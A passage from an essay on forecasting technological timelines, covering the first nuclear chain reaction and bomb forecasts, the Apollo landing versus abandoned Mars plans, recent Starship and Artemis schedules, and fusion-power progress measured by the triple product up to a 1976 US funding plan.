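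In the spring of 1934 Szilard applied for a patent that set out the laws of a nuclear chain reaction, including the idea that it needs a certain minimum quantity of material. He had recently read a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in a 1956 war, and he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. The application did not identify an element that would work. Szilard proposed beryllium because its published mass, compared with that of helium, suggested that it should break apart and release a neutron. But the published mass of helium was wrong, and beryllium is stable. The application mentioned uranium only as an example of an element with energy to release.

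Szilard had a correct theory of the chain reaction with one unsolved problem, and he did not know whether it had a solution. He thought of hiring someone to test all 92 elements in turn, but found no physicist enthusiastic about the idea.

Enrico Fermi was already doing similar experiments in Rome for other reasons. From March 1934 he bombarded one element after another with neutrons to see which became radioactive. When his group reached uranium, they covered it with aluminium foil to block the particles it gives off naturally, but the foil also blocked the fragments of any nucleus that split. The German chemist Ida Noddack wrote that his results might mean uranium was breaking up, but Fermi found this too speculative. Without the foil, physicists might have had the missing element about four years earlier, and nobody outside Fermi's laboratory could have known how close he was to finding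 it.

Szilard kept looking until late 1938, when experiments on indium, his last hope, also failed. On 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, an element a little over half as heavy as uranium, among the products of uranium bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained in January that the uranium nucleus had split in two, releasing a large amount of energy. Szilard heard the news within weeks and telegraphed the Admiralty to cancel his withdrawal. Anyone who had judged the prospects of a chain reaction in mid-December by the confidence of Szilard, its leading enthusiast, would have thought them poor.

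### "Ten per cent"

Szilard thought at once that the fragments of a split nucleus must emit neutrons, and he wanted physicists to keep quiet about it. He asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University in New York, to pass this request on to Fermi, who had just arrived there from Italy. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Rabi and Szilard went to ask him why, and he said there was a remote possibility of a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by "remote", and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Szilard told this story many years later, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has since made it well known in debates about AI.

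Fermi's estimate covered two separate questions: whether fission released neutrons, and whether it released enough of them. The first took little time to answer. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in a single afternoon. Fermi's experiment found them too. Opinion changed less than one might expect. That month George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, told the US Navy that uranium might make an extraordinary explosive, but that his own feeling was that "the probabilities are against this". Fermi spent the summer on cosmic rays. Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt in August, and the resulting $6,000 reached Columbia early in 1940.

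Byers (2002), in *Fermi and Szilard*, notes that during their work together in 1939 and 1940 Szilard believed a bomb was possible while Fermi was sceptical, although they were looking at the same experiments. According to Szilard, both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. On this account, Fermi's "ten per cent" reflected his idea of caution as well as the evidence, and an outsider could not have separated the two.

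### The multiplication factor

Early measurements could also mislead. In the spring of 1939 Fermi, Szilard and Herbert Anderson put uranium in water, which slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. They found that the uranium gave out more neutrons than it absorbed, and were inclined to think that such a system would sustain a chain reaction. A visiting physicist, George Placzek, pointed out that the water absorbed too many neutrons. Using less water would not help, because the uranium would then capture more neutrons without splitting. The group needed a measure that included all the ways neutrons were lost.

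That quantity is the *multiplication factor*, k, the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. Take 1,000 neutrons. If k is 0.99, there are 990 in the next generation, about 366 after a hundred generations and practically none after a thousand. If k is 1.01, there are 1,010 in the next generation, about 2,700 after a hundred and about 21 million after a thousand. A difference of two hundredths separates a reaction that dies out from one that grows, and thousands of generations can pass in a second. (A reactor is controllable because slightly under 1 per cent of the neutrons appear some seconds late, which slows the growth when k is only just above 1.)

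Fermi and Szilard chose graphite to slow the neutrons. There was not yet enough pure graphite and uranium for a full-sized reactor, or *pile*, so Fermi's group built small stacks of graphite bricks with lumps of uranium oxide spaced through them, and put a steady source of neutrons at the bottom. The number of neutrons fell with height, but less steeply when the stack contained uranium. From the rate of decrease, the physicists could calculate k for an infinitely large pile of the same pattern, from which no neutrons could escape.

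Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official 1945 account, gives a first value of about 0.87 for the neutron multiplication factor, k, in the autumn of 1941. Everyone agreed that purer materials and better spacing would raise k, but nobody could be certain that it would pass 1. The commercial graphite contained only about one part of boron in 500,000, but boron absorbs neutrons so strongly that even this was undesirable. Over the next year chemical companies learned to make purer graphite and uranium, and k rose with the purity.

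| Date | Uranium in the test pile | k |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1941 | Commercial oxide, 2 to 5 per cent impurities | 0.87 |
| By March 1942 | Oxide, with improved materials and spacing | 0.918 |
| May 1942 | Oxide with under 1 per cent impurities | 0.98 |
| July 1942 | Highly purified oxide | 1.007 |
| August 1942 | Still purer oxide | 1.014 |
| September to November 1942 | Best oxide; uranium metal | 1.04; 1.07 |

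The March and August figures come from Invention & Technology, which also gives a slightly lower July value of 1.004. The other figures come from Smyth.

These numbers were a better guide than the opinions of 1939 because they showed how far k was from 1 and how fast it was rising. Between the autumn of 1941 and May 1942, k rose by 0.11 in roughly seven months. At that rate the remaining 0.02 would have taken a little over a month, and k passed 1 in July. Two measurements are weak evidence of a trend, but the physicists also knew why k was rising, so they could predict the effect of the next improvement. On 1 July 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the work in Chicago, predicted a k between 1.04 and 1.05 for highly purified oxide and graphite with the air removed. By November k had reached 1.04 with the best oxide.

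A pile with a k of 0.9 can't sustain a chain reaction, but its instruments show how far k is below 1. The Wright brothers' predecessors had no such measurement, since an underpowered aeroplane just stays on the ground.

The reactor followed quickly. On 16 November 1942 the team began stacking graphite in a squash court at the University of Chicago, using materials worth about $1 million by the Nuclear Museum's estimate. They measured the neutrons after every shift. By 30 November, when they laid the 52nd layer, Fermi had calculated that the pile would become self-sustaining at the 56th, and he asked for a 57th to be safe. On 2 December he had a control rod drawn out in stages and checked each reading with his slide rule. The reaction became self-sustaining at the expected point.

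The first reactor ran at half a watt and later at 200 watts. Smyth calculates that at 200 watts it would have needed at least 70,000 years to make enough plutonium, an artificial element suitable for bombs, for a single weapon. The plutonium route depended on k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, but Smyth overstates its importance when he writes that the success of the whole uranium project depended on it. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily, which engineers could separate from ordinary uranium without a reactor. Knowing that k was above 1 therefore helped little in predicting when a bomb would be ready.

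### Dates for the bomb

Forecasts of the bomb began in March 1940, when Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, a secret paper for the British government. They thought that separating enough uranium-235 would take several months in the most favourable circumstances. They said that the only uncertainty was how much a bomb required, and admitted that they knew too little about large chemical plants to estimate the cost. A note added in 1994 describes a "surprising slip" in one of their constants, which made their estimate of the uranium needed about thirty times too small. The mistake may have helped the project by making the job look manageable.

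Their paper led to the MAUD Committee, a group of British scientists who reported in July 1941. The MAUD Committee (1941) wrote that its members had started "with more skepticism than belief" but had changed their minds as the work went on. Imperial Chemical Industries, a large manufacturer, estimated that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943, assuming no major and entirely unforeseen difficulty. Another adviser thought it would take one or two months to work out how to set the bomb off, and that others could do this in parallel without causing a delay.

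A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences (1941) reported on 6 November that bombs might be available in significant quantity within three or four years "if all possible effort is spent on the program", but warned that any estimate of time was very rough. It guessed that a separation plant would cost $50 million to $100 million and everything else about $30 million.

Leslie Groves, the army general who took charge of the American project in September 1942, made the easiest forecast. In December 1944 he told his superiors that the first weapon should be ready about 1 August 1945. He repeated the date in *Atomic Fission Bombs* (Groves, 1945), a memorandum of 23 April 1945 to the secretary of war.

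| Forecast | Made | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls | March 1940 | Several months, at best, to separate the uranium | More than five years |
| MAUD Committee | July 1941 | Material for a first bomb by the end of 1943 | July 1945, about a year and a half late |
| National Academy of Sciences | November 1941 | Bombs in significant quantity in three or four years | First used after three years and nine months |
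| Groves | December 1944 | First weapon about 1 August 1945 | Ready by the end of July, used on 6 August |

The table slightly overrates the Academy's forecast, because two bombs in August 1945 hardly amount to a "significant quantity", though more were on the way. The Academy's cost estimate was also far too low. The project cost about $2 billion, at least fifteen times the estimate, although the $2 billion included plutonium works that the estimate left out.

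The MAUD forecast was better than it looks. The committee warned that any considerable delay in starting would delay the bomb by the same amount, and Britain did not build the plant. In December 1942 the Americans decided to build three major plants. The committee's estimate of two and a half years, counted from then, gives about June 1945, very close to what happened. But a critic could just as well count from December 1941, when the Americans made research an all-out effort, and the estimate would then be more than a year too short. It is easier to choose a starting date in hindsight than in advance.

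### The plutonium setback

None of these schedules accounted for the project's worst technical surprise. By the end of 1942, chemists had made about 500 micrograms of pure plutonium salts, less than the size of a pinhead, from uranium they had bombarded using particle accelerators called cyclotrons. According to Smyth, they already considered plutonium's chemistry as well understood as that of several familiar elements. The government then built large reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, to produce plutonium in quantity.

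In the summer of 1944 physicists at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, confirmed that plutonium from a reactor differed from the cyclotron samples and could not be used in the simpler of their two kinds of bomb. Nobody could have tested reactor-made plutonium earlier, since there was none until reactors were running. The laboratory turned most of its effort to the harder kind of bomb, whose design was still unsolved. Groves had hoped to have that weapon in the late spring of 1945, but he admitted in his April memorandum that scientific difficulties had "dissipated" those hopes.

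His revised dates were good but cautious. He expected enough material for a test in early July and the first usable bombs in late August. The test took place on 16 July, and the second bomb fell on Nagasaki on 9 August. That bomb was also at least three times as powerful as he had predicted.

### Why the later forecasts were better

The forecasts became more accurate even relative to how far ahead they were made. The uranium took about 60 per cent longer than the MAUD Committee had allowed when forecasting two and a half years ahead, while Groves, forecasting seven months ahead, was right to within a few days.

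Better measurements explain only part of this. The Academy's committee had a good theory of the chain reaction but still could not estimate within a factor of fifty how much uranium a bomb needed. It was also wrong about methods. It called both the centrifuge and diffusion through porous barriers "definitely adequate" for separating uranium. The project did not use centrifuges in its plants, and in April 1945 it was still finishing sections of the diffusion plant. Until then, only an electromagnetic method had brought uranium to the required purity. Smyth, a Princeton physicist on the project, had raised that method at an earlier meeting and learned that people considered it impossible. Since the committee was wrong about the route, it was probably somewhat lucky to be right about the date.

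The project could also absorb such mistakes because it pursued several methods at once, which made its schedule much less sensitive to any single failure. In December 1942 its leaders decided to build plants for three methods because they thought at least one would prove unworkable. When plutonium failed in the simpler bomb, the uranium weapon stayed on schedule. This approach was expensive, and by April 1945 more than 90,000 people were working at the three main sites. The Academy had made its estimate conditional on all possible effort. A month later, the attack on Pearl Harbor brought the United States into the war and made that effort politically possible.

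Groves had a further advantage because by the end of 1944 the uranium weapon had almost no unsolved problems, and he didn't think it needed a full-scale test. The remaining work was mostly producing enough uranium-235, and a manager could work out from a plant's weekly output when there would be enough. He was much less sure of the plutonium weapon, which still had unsolved problems, and his earlier date for it had already slipped.

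Comparison with Germany gives a rough idea of how much commitment mattered. Hahn and Strassmann had discovered fission there, and in 1941 the British knew that Germany was going to great trouble to obtain heavy water, which can replace graphite in a reactor. But the German government never spent nearly as much as the American government, and its scientists' last experimental reactor, early in 1945, failed to sustain a chain reaction. Money was not the only difference, since the German scientists were also working under bombing and without several colleagues whom the Nazis had driven abroad.

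## The Moon landing and the Mars expedition

On 25 May 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home before the end of the decade. In the same speech he asked for another $23 million to speed up work on a nuclear rocket, which might "some day" take people beyond the Moon. Astronauts landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969. The nuclear rocket never flew, and nobody has been to Mars. The Moon and Mars journeys make a closer comparison than the American and German bomb projects, because many of the same engineers planned both journeys for the same agency and meant to launch them on the same rocket.

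### A fleet for Mars

Wernher von Braun led the development of the V-2 missile in Nazi Germany, and after the war the US Army took him to New Mexico. There, in 1947 and 1948, he relieved his boredom by writing a novel about an expedition to Mars. The novel didn't come out until 2006, but a West German publisher released its mathematical appendix in 1952 as *Das Marsprojekt*, and an English edition, *The Mars Project*, followed in 1953.

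Von Braun wanted ten ships of about 4,000 tons each and a crew of 70. Winged ferry rockets would carry the parts into Earth orbit, burning 5,583 tons of nitric acid and alcohol per flight to deliver about 40 tons of cargo. The plan required 950 flights and 5.32 million tons of propellant, roughly ten times the aviation fuel that the Berlin Airlift burned in six months. He estimated that the propellant would cost $500 million. After an eight-month coast, one party would land a glider on a polar ice cap, because he thought no other ground was certain to be smooth. The party would then drive 4,000 miles to the equator and build a landing strip for two more gliders. The whole trip would last about three years.

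Most of this was careful exploratory engineering, using known propellants and orbits. But the landing relied on gliders, which need air, and astronomers of the time thought Mars had much more of it than it does. In 1965 the Mariner 4 probe found an atmosphere less than one per cent as dense as the Earth's, too thin for von Braun's gliders. So he had shown how people could reach an orbit around Mars, but not how they could land.

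He did not think the design showed when anyone would go. In *Collier's* magazine in 1954 he wrote that man would surely reach Mars, but that "it will be a century or more before he's ready".

### Eight years to the Moon

When Kennedy spoke, the United States had fifteen minutes of experience with human spaceflight, from Alan Shepard's flight three weeks earlier. NASA had not yet chosen how to get to the Moon. It could send one enormous rocket straight to the surface, assemble a ship in Earth orbit, or leave the main ship orbiting the Moon while a small lander went down and came back. In July 1962 it chose the third option, which needed only one large rocket per trip but required two spacecraft to meet in orbit around the Moon. No two spacecraft had yet met in space.

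These were the main open sub-problems of 1961, with the flights that closed them:

| Open in May 1961 | Closed by | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Can people stay weightless for as long as the trip takes? | Gemini 5 (8 days) and Gemini 7 (14 days) | August and December 1965 |
| Can two spacecraft find each other in orbit? | Gemini 6 and Gemini 7 | December 1965 |
| Can they dock? | Gemini 8 | March 1966 |
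| Will the Moon's surface bear a lander? | Surveyor 1, without a crew | June 1966 |
| Can an astronaut work outside in a spacesuit? | Gemini 12 | November 1966 |
| Will a big enough rocket fly, and will the capsule survive re-entry at the speed of a return from the Moon? | Apollo 4, without a crew | November 1967 |
| Can a crew reach lunar orbit and come back? | Apollo 8 | December 1968 |
| Can a crew fly the lander and dock it again? | Apollo 9, then Apollo 10 at the Moon | March and May 1969 |

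Apollo 4 was the first flight of the Saturn V, the 111-metre rocket that von Braun's team had developed for the Moon. *Humans to Mars*, a NASA history of Mars mission plans, describes how the flight also tested the capsule's heat shield. An engine drove the capsule back into the atmosphere at about 40,000 kilometres an hour, the shield reached 2,760 degrees Celsius, and the capsule came down 10 kilometres from its target.

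A fire during an Apollo ground test in January 1967 killed three astronauts, and no Americans flew in space for the next twenty months. In 1968 the lander fell behind schedule, so Apollo 8 could not test it in Earth orbit as planned. George Low, who managed the spacecraft programme in Houston, proposed sending Apollo 8 round the Moon without it. This left the crew without the backup engine and air supply that the lander would have provided, but it let the programme solve a different problem during the delay. NASA met its deadline for the landing five months early.

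The engineers of 1961 faced difficult problems, but they could name nearly all of them and test most of them one at a time. Szilard, by contrast, had spent years not knowing whether the element he needed existed.

They also had a great deal of money. NASA's share of all federal spending was under one per cent in 1961 and then changed as follows:

| Fiscal year | 1962 | 1963 | 1964 | 1965 | 1966 | 1967 | 1968 | 1969 | 1970 |
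|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's share (%) | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

Apollo took more than half of NASA's budget at its peak and cost about $25 billion in all. *The Post-Apollo Space Program* (1969), by the Space Task Group that President Richard Nixon set up to plan what should follow Apollo, put the peak workforce at 420,000, including contractors. A forecaster in 1963 could see that the government was serious about landing on the Moon without understanding rockets, because NASA's share of the federal budget had roughly doubled in a year.

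### Two nuclear engines

A rocket gains speed by throwing material backwards, and the faster it throws the material, the less it has to carry to reach a given speed. A rocket powered by nuclear energy can throw material much faster than one that burns fuel, so planners of Mars flights kept returning to the idea.

In 1958 a group at General Atomic in San Diego began Project Orion, a study of a ship that would drop small nuclear bombs behind it and explode them one after another. The debris would strike a heavy plate, and shock absorbers between the plate and the cabin would soften the blows. Members of the team talked of reaching Mars by 1965 and Saturn by 1970. In November 1959 they flew a one-metre model on a series of chemical explosions, and it rose about 180 feet and stayed stable. In an earlier nuclear test in the Pacific, graphite-coated steel spheres hung about 30 feet from the bomb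 had survived with little damage.

Neither test came close to reproducing the hundreds of nuclear blasts the ship would have had to withstand. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space, which ruled out the tests that would have shown whether it could. The Air Force could not find a military use for such a large ship, NASA did not want to take over the project, and funding ran out in 1965 after about $11 million had been spent. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who had worked on Orion, blamed politics. The treaty and the agencies' lack of interest did end the project, but nobody knows whether the ship would have worked.

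The nuclear rocket in Kennedy's speech offers better evidence, because engineers did get its engine working. The design, later called NERVA, used a reactor to heat hydrogen and expel it through a nozzle. The early ground tests, in December 1961 and the autumn of 1962, shot melting pieces of uranium fuel out of the nozzle. On 12 December 1962 Kennedy postponed the first test in space, saying money had to go to programmes that would bring a result, "first, our [M]oon landing, and then consider Mars". In August 1963 another test showed that vibration was breaking up the fuel, a fairly easy problem to fix.

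President Lyndon Johnson still cancelled the test in space in December 1963. By December 1967 an engine had run for an hour without trouble, yet according to *Humans to Mars* the annual budget fell from $181.1 million in 1964 to $91.1 million in fiscal 1969. Two forecasts from 1963 were wrong because the date of a flight depended on the budget as well as the engine. In May the head of the government's nuclear rocket office did not expect a flight until the mid-1970s. In October, encouraged by the successful engine test, a manager at the engine's manufacturer predicted one in 1967.

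### Mars in 1982

On 4 August 1969, fifteen days after the Moon landing, von Braun presented a new plan to the Space Task Group. Two 800-ton ships, each carrying six people, would leave Earth orbit under nuclear power on 12 November 1981 and reach Mars on 9 August 1982. Landing parties would spend 30 to 60 days on the surface. The crews would fly past Venus on the way home and arrive on 14 August 1983. By 1989 there could be a base on Mars for 50 people. The plan was far smaller than his 40,000-ton fleet, and it used a conical lander, based on the Apollo capsule, that an aircraft company had designed for the real Martian atmosphere.

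Von Braun could name the day because the positions of the planets determine when a ship should leave, but they do not determine whether anyone will pay for the trip. Price estimates varied widely. In a detailed study published in January 1968, Boeing put the cost of a similar programme at $29 billion, while later that year the government's Budget Bureau expected $40 billion to $100 billion.

The Space Task Group concluded that NASA could land people on Mars within 15 years. Its options included a launch in the mid-1980s if annual spending rose to between $8 billion and $10 billion, and a launch in 1986 on a smaller budget. The option with the smallest budget had no launch date. The group recommended only that the country aim for Mars before the end of the century.

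By then the important decisions had gone against a Mars expedition. In August 1967 Congress had cut all the money for planning flights to Mars. On 1 August 1968 James Webb, who ran NASA, refused to order parts for more Saturn Vs, so production of von Braun's launcher had been shutting down for a year when he gave his talk. A Gallup poll in 1969 found 53 per cent of Americans against a Mars mission and 39 per cent for it. Even Senator Clinton Anderson, the nuclear rocket's chief supporter, said in July that "now is not the time" to commit to Mars. In March 1970 Nixon said the country would "eventually" send men to Mars.

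### Money or difficulty

Commitment helps explain why NASA reached the Moon but not Mars, though it may not be the whole explanation. For Mars, NASA had the rocket, an engine that worked on the ground and a more detailed design than it had for the Moon in 1961, but it lacked a reason to go that Congress would pay for. Senator J. W. Fulbright said the main purpose of going to the Moon had been to beat the Russians, and the United States had done that by August 1969.

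But Mars is also much harder. Apollo 11 took eight days, and in 1969 nobody had spent more than fourteen days in space. The Space Task Group was considering flights of 500 to 600 days, and it listed reliable life support, power and propulsion for such a voyage among the things still to develop. An Apollo spacecraft weighed about 50 tons, while von Braun's two ships weighed 1,600 tons together. NASA flew three crewed Apollo missions in the seven months before the landing, each building on the last. No Mars programme could fly successive test missions to Mars that quickly, because opportunities to leave come only about every 26 months.

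Difficulty and commitment are also hard to separate, because a harder project costs more and gives politicians more reason to refuse. NERVA comes closest to separating them, because its funding shrank while its technical prospects improved. That is good evidence that engineering success alone does not attract commitment, but it does not show that Apollo-sized budgets would have put people on Mars in 1982. The 15-year estimate came largely from people who wanted the work, though they had just met the deadline for the Moon landing.

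A forecaster in 1969 could still have predicted the outcome for Mars without settling these engineering questions, because it was public knowledge that the rocket an expedition would have flown on had gone out of production.

### Two designs that came true

Epoch AI's two examples of successful exploratory engineering also come from spaceflight, and their authors' expectations about timing are instructive. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published a formula for the speed a rocket can reach:

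final speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch ÷ mass when the fuel is gone)

Reaching orbit takes a change in speed of roughly 9 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Liquid hydrogen and oxygen give an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres per second, so the natural logarithm of the ratio of launch weight to empty weight must be 2. The ratio is then about 7.4, which is hard but possible. Gunpowder gives an exhaust speed of about 1 kilometre per second, so the ratio would have to be about 8,100, which is impossible in practice.

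Tsiolkovsky was right about liquid fuel, but he worked on rockets for forty years believing that trips to Mars would begin only after many hundreds of years. He said so in a May Day radio address in the 1930s. By then he had changed his mind about the pace, and thought many of his listeners would live to see the first journey beyond the atmosphere, which Yuri Gagarin made in 1961.

The British writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed his relay satellites in 1945. A satellite just above the Earth's surface would circle it in about 84 minutes, and the time for one orbit grows with the distance from the Earth's centre raised to the power 1.5. An orbit that takes a day, about 17 times as long, must therefore be about 6.6 times the Earth's radius from the centre, or some 36,000 kilometres above the ground. A satellite at that height over the equator stays at a fixed point in the sky, and three of them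 can cover nearly the whole world. In a letter that year, Clarke guessed that such satellites were perhaps half a century away. The first geostationary satellite, Syncom 3, was launched in August 1964, 19 years later.

Clarke assumed that his relay stations would need crews. Von Braun gave his Mars fleet a crew of 70 partly because he expected them to run nearly everything by hand, and in 1952 he thought television from the Moon was impractical. Neither man foresaw how quickly electronics would improve, and that mistake made the satellite forecast too late. Both were right about the machine but too pessimistic about the date, while NASA's planners in 1969 were too optimistic, so a forecast can miss the date in either direction even when the physics is sound.

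### Dates announced since 2016

Private money has since revived the Mars plans. In September 2016 Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, presented a scheme for settling Mars with very large reusable rockets, now called Starship. His dates have moved a good deal:

| Announced | First landing without a crew | First flight with a crew |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2018, with a smaller capsule | 2024 |
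| 2017 | 2022 | 2024 |
| 2024 | 2026 | 2028 |
| December 2026 | 2031 or 2032 | No date |

*Musk Embraces the Moon* (2026) reports that Musk changed his plans in February, saying that SpaceX would build a city on the Moon first and start on Mars in "about 5 to 7 years". One reason he gave was that ships can leave for the Moon every ten days, so engineers can learn faster. The estimate of five to six years until a first Mars landing comes from a December interview, reported in Life.ru's *Маск рассчитывает посадить Starship на Марс через пять-шесть лет* (2026). In 2017 the first landing was expected in five years, and the expected wait is no shorter now. In May 2026 SpaceX also announced a two-year crewed flight past Mars but gave no date, as Wicho (2026) pointed out in *SpaceX anuncia la primera (e inverosímil) misión tripulada de un Starship*.

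Starship has advanced, but behind schedule. It first reached orbit on 28 September 2026 and released its satellites, but SpaceX ended the flight early for safety, according to AP's *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* (2026). SpaceX must also learn to refuel Starship in space before the rocket can go to the Moon or Mars, and it had not yet done so by February.

Like Apollo, NASA's Artemis programme to return to the Moon had a political deadline. In March 2019 the White House told NASA to land by 2024, four years earlier than NASA had planned. For fiscal 2021 Congress voted only about a quarter of the money NASA had requested for the lander. The target slipped year by year, and since mid-2025 it has been 2028 again. The Space Task Group thought Apollo's fixed date had helped as a basis for planning and budgets, but the 2024 date did not secure the lander budget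 NASA requested.

Artemis II carried four astronauts round the Moon and back safely in the spring of 2026. That February NASA had added a 2027 flight in Earth orbit before the landing, to practise docking with the landers that SpaceX and Blue Origin are building. Live Science's *NASA announces sweeping overhaul of Artemis return to moon* compares this flight to Apollo 9. By September the docking flight was about three months behind, and Sauers (2026), in *Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028*, quotes NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, calling a launch in the summer of 2027 the "best-case scenario". In October NASA was still aiming to land by the end of 2028 and had not chosen between the two landers, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026).

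The spacesuits may be even later. NASA's inspector general concluded in the spring that they might not be ready until 2031, according to *NASA Shares Early Planning for Artemis III*, though their manufacturer says it can meet the 2028 date. China plans to land its own astronauts by 2030, so the United States again has a rival.

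## Fusion power, 1955 to 2026

Nuclear fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does, whereas the reactors and bombs of the 1940s split heavy ones. The usual fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen that fuse to make helium and a fast neutron. Hydrogen bombs have released fusion energy since 1952, but nobody has yet built a fusion power station. Supporters of fusion often blame a lack of money for the delay, as supporters of a Mars expedition do. The claim is easier to examine for fusion, because in 1976 American officials estimated when a reactor would be ready under each of several budgets.

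### The triple product

Nuclei repel each other, so they join only if they collide very fast, which in practice takes temperatures above 100 million degrees. At that heat the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have come loose from their nuclei, and it cools at once if it touches a wall. Most researchers hold it in place with magnets, usually in a *tokamak*, a ring-shaped chamber that Soviet physicists invented. Others crush a pellet of fuel with lasers so quickly that it burns before it flies apart.

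In 1955 John Lawson, an engineer at the British atomic laboratory at Harwell, worked out how well a plasma must keep its heat. If a cubic metre contains *n* nuclei at temperature *T*, it holds heat equal to 3*nT*. If that heat would drain away in a time *τ*, the *confinement time*, the plasma loses 3*nT* ÷ *τ* every second. Fusion replaces some of the loss, because a fifth of the energy of each reaction stays behind with the helium nucleus. The number of reactions rises with *n*², since doubling the density gives each nucleus twice as many partners. Between about 120 and 230 million degrees it also rises roughly with *T*². With *C* as a constant of the fuel, the plasma keeps itself hot when

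*C* × *n*²*T*² > 3*nT* ÷ *τ*, which simplifies to *nTτ* > 3 ÷ *C*

The left-hand side, density times temperature times confinement time, is the *triple product*, the key variable for fusion. Physicists measure *T* in kiloelectronvolts (1 keV is about 11.6 million degrees), and in those units the threshold for deuterium and tritium is about 3 × 10²¹. A tokamak needs more, because researchers quote the values at the centre, where the plasma is hottest. The designers of ITER, an international tokamak under construction in France, plan for 7.4 × 10²¹ in a plasma that produces ten times the power its heaters supply, and a power plant would need something similar. Producing only as much power as the heaters supply takes about 10²¹.

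The measure has limits. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, call Lawson's conditions only one of many equally important factors in whether a design becomes a commercial plant. A designer can make up for low density with longer confinement, but nothing makes up for low temperature. The American experiment MagLIF has passed 10²¹ at only 2.6 keV and is far from breakeven.

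### Bhabha and ZETA

In the best-known fusion forecast, Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's atomic energy programme, predicted in August 1955 that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. He was opening a United Nations conference in Geneva. Time magazine called the prediction "a bold prophecy", and Scientific American counted it among the conference's major surprises. Bhabha argued mostly that controlled fusion was feasible. He said that no known science showed it to be impossible, and noted that Fermi's first reactor was not yet fifteen years old. In effect he used fission as his reference class. But Fermi could use small stacks of graphite to measure how close he was to success, and nobody in 1955 had a comparable figure for fusion.

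According to a story in Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, a reporter at the next conference asked Bhabha how long the work would take now, and he replied, "Twenty minus two." The two conferences were three years apart, so the story may have changed in retelling.

In January 1958, Harwell announced that a ring-shaped machine called ZETA had heated deuterium to about five million degrees and produced neutrons, a sign of fusion. Harwell's director, John Cockcroft, told reporters he was 90 per cent certain the neutrons came from the heat of the plasma. By May, physicists had found that the neutrons' energy depended on their direction. This meant instabilities had accelerated a small number of nuclei around the ring, while the rest stayed too cool to fuse. Harwell withdrew the claim. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) gives ZETA's temperature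 as about one million degrees. Its triple product was some three million times too small.

### Progress to 1995

Most of that gap closed within forty years. These are values from Wurzel and Hsu's tables, in keV seconds per cubic metre:

| Machine | Year | Triple product |
|---|---|---|
| ZETA (Britain) | 1957 | 9 × 10¹⁴ |
| T-3 (Soviet Union) | 1969 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| PLT (United States) | 1976 | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |
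| Alcator A (United States) | 1978 | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Alcator C (United States) | 1984 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| JET (Europe, in Britain) | 1991 | 6.1 × 10²⁰ |
| TFTR (United States) | 1995 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |
| JET | 2023 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| SPARC (United States) | 2027, projected | about 6 × 10²¹ |
| ITER (international) | 2039, projected | 7.4 × 10²¹ |

The triple product rose about 40,000-fold in the 26 years between T-3 and TFTR, doubling roughly every 20 months. TFTR reached about a ninth of the ITER value. No tokamak has since beaten TFTR's triple product, although the trend in 1995 implied that one would reach the ITER value in five or six years.

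Part of the reason is that the triple product depends on the size of the machine. Heat takes longer to escape from a larger plasma, so the surest way to raise the triple product was to build a bigger tokamak, and each one cost much more than the last. Fermi's group could raise k by buying purer graphite, but fusion researchers in 1995 needed a plasma roughly ten times the volume of JET's, and no government was willing to build one alone.

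JET produced 59 megajoules of fusion energy in 2021 and 69 in 2023, each time more than any earlier experiment. Headlines about these records can mislead, because JET's fusion gain, the energy out divided by the heating energy in, was only 0.33 and 0.37, compared with about 0.67 for its best shot in 1997. JET's researchers were practising long pulses for ITER rather than trying for a record gain.

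### The 1976 plan

In 1979 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that earlier predictions of breakeven had been "overly optimistic", and that dates had slipped as researchers moved from one type of machine to another. By then the government's fusion planners had tried a different kind of forecast. The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) set out five programmes, or "Logics", each with its own level of funding and its own date for a demonstration power plant. The costs are in 1978 dollars, from fiscal 1978 until the plant starts up:

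| Logic | Demonstration plant | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| I. Level-of-effort research | "might never be built" | Not given |
| II. Moderately expanding | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effective effort | Around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

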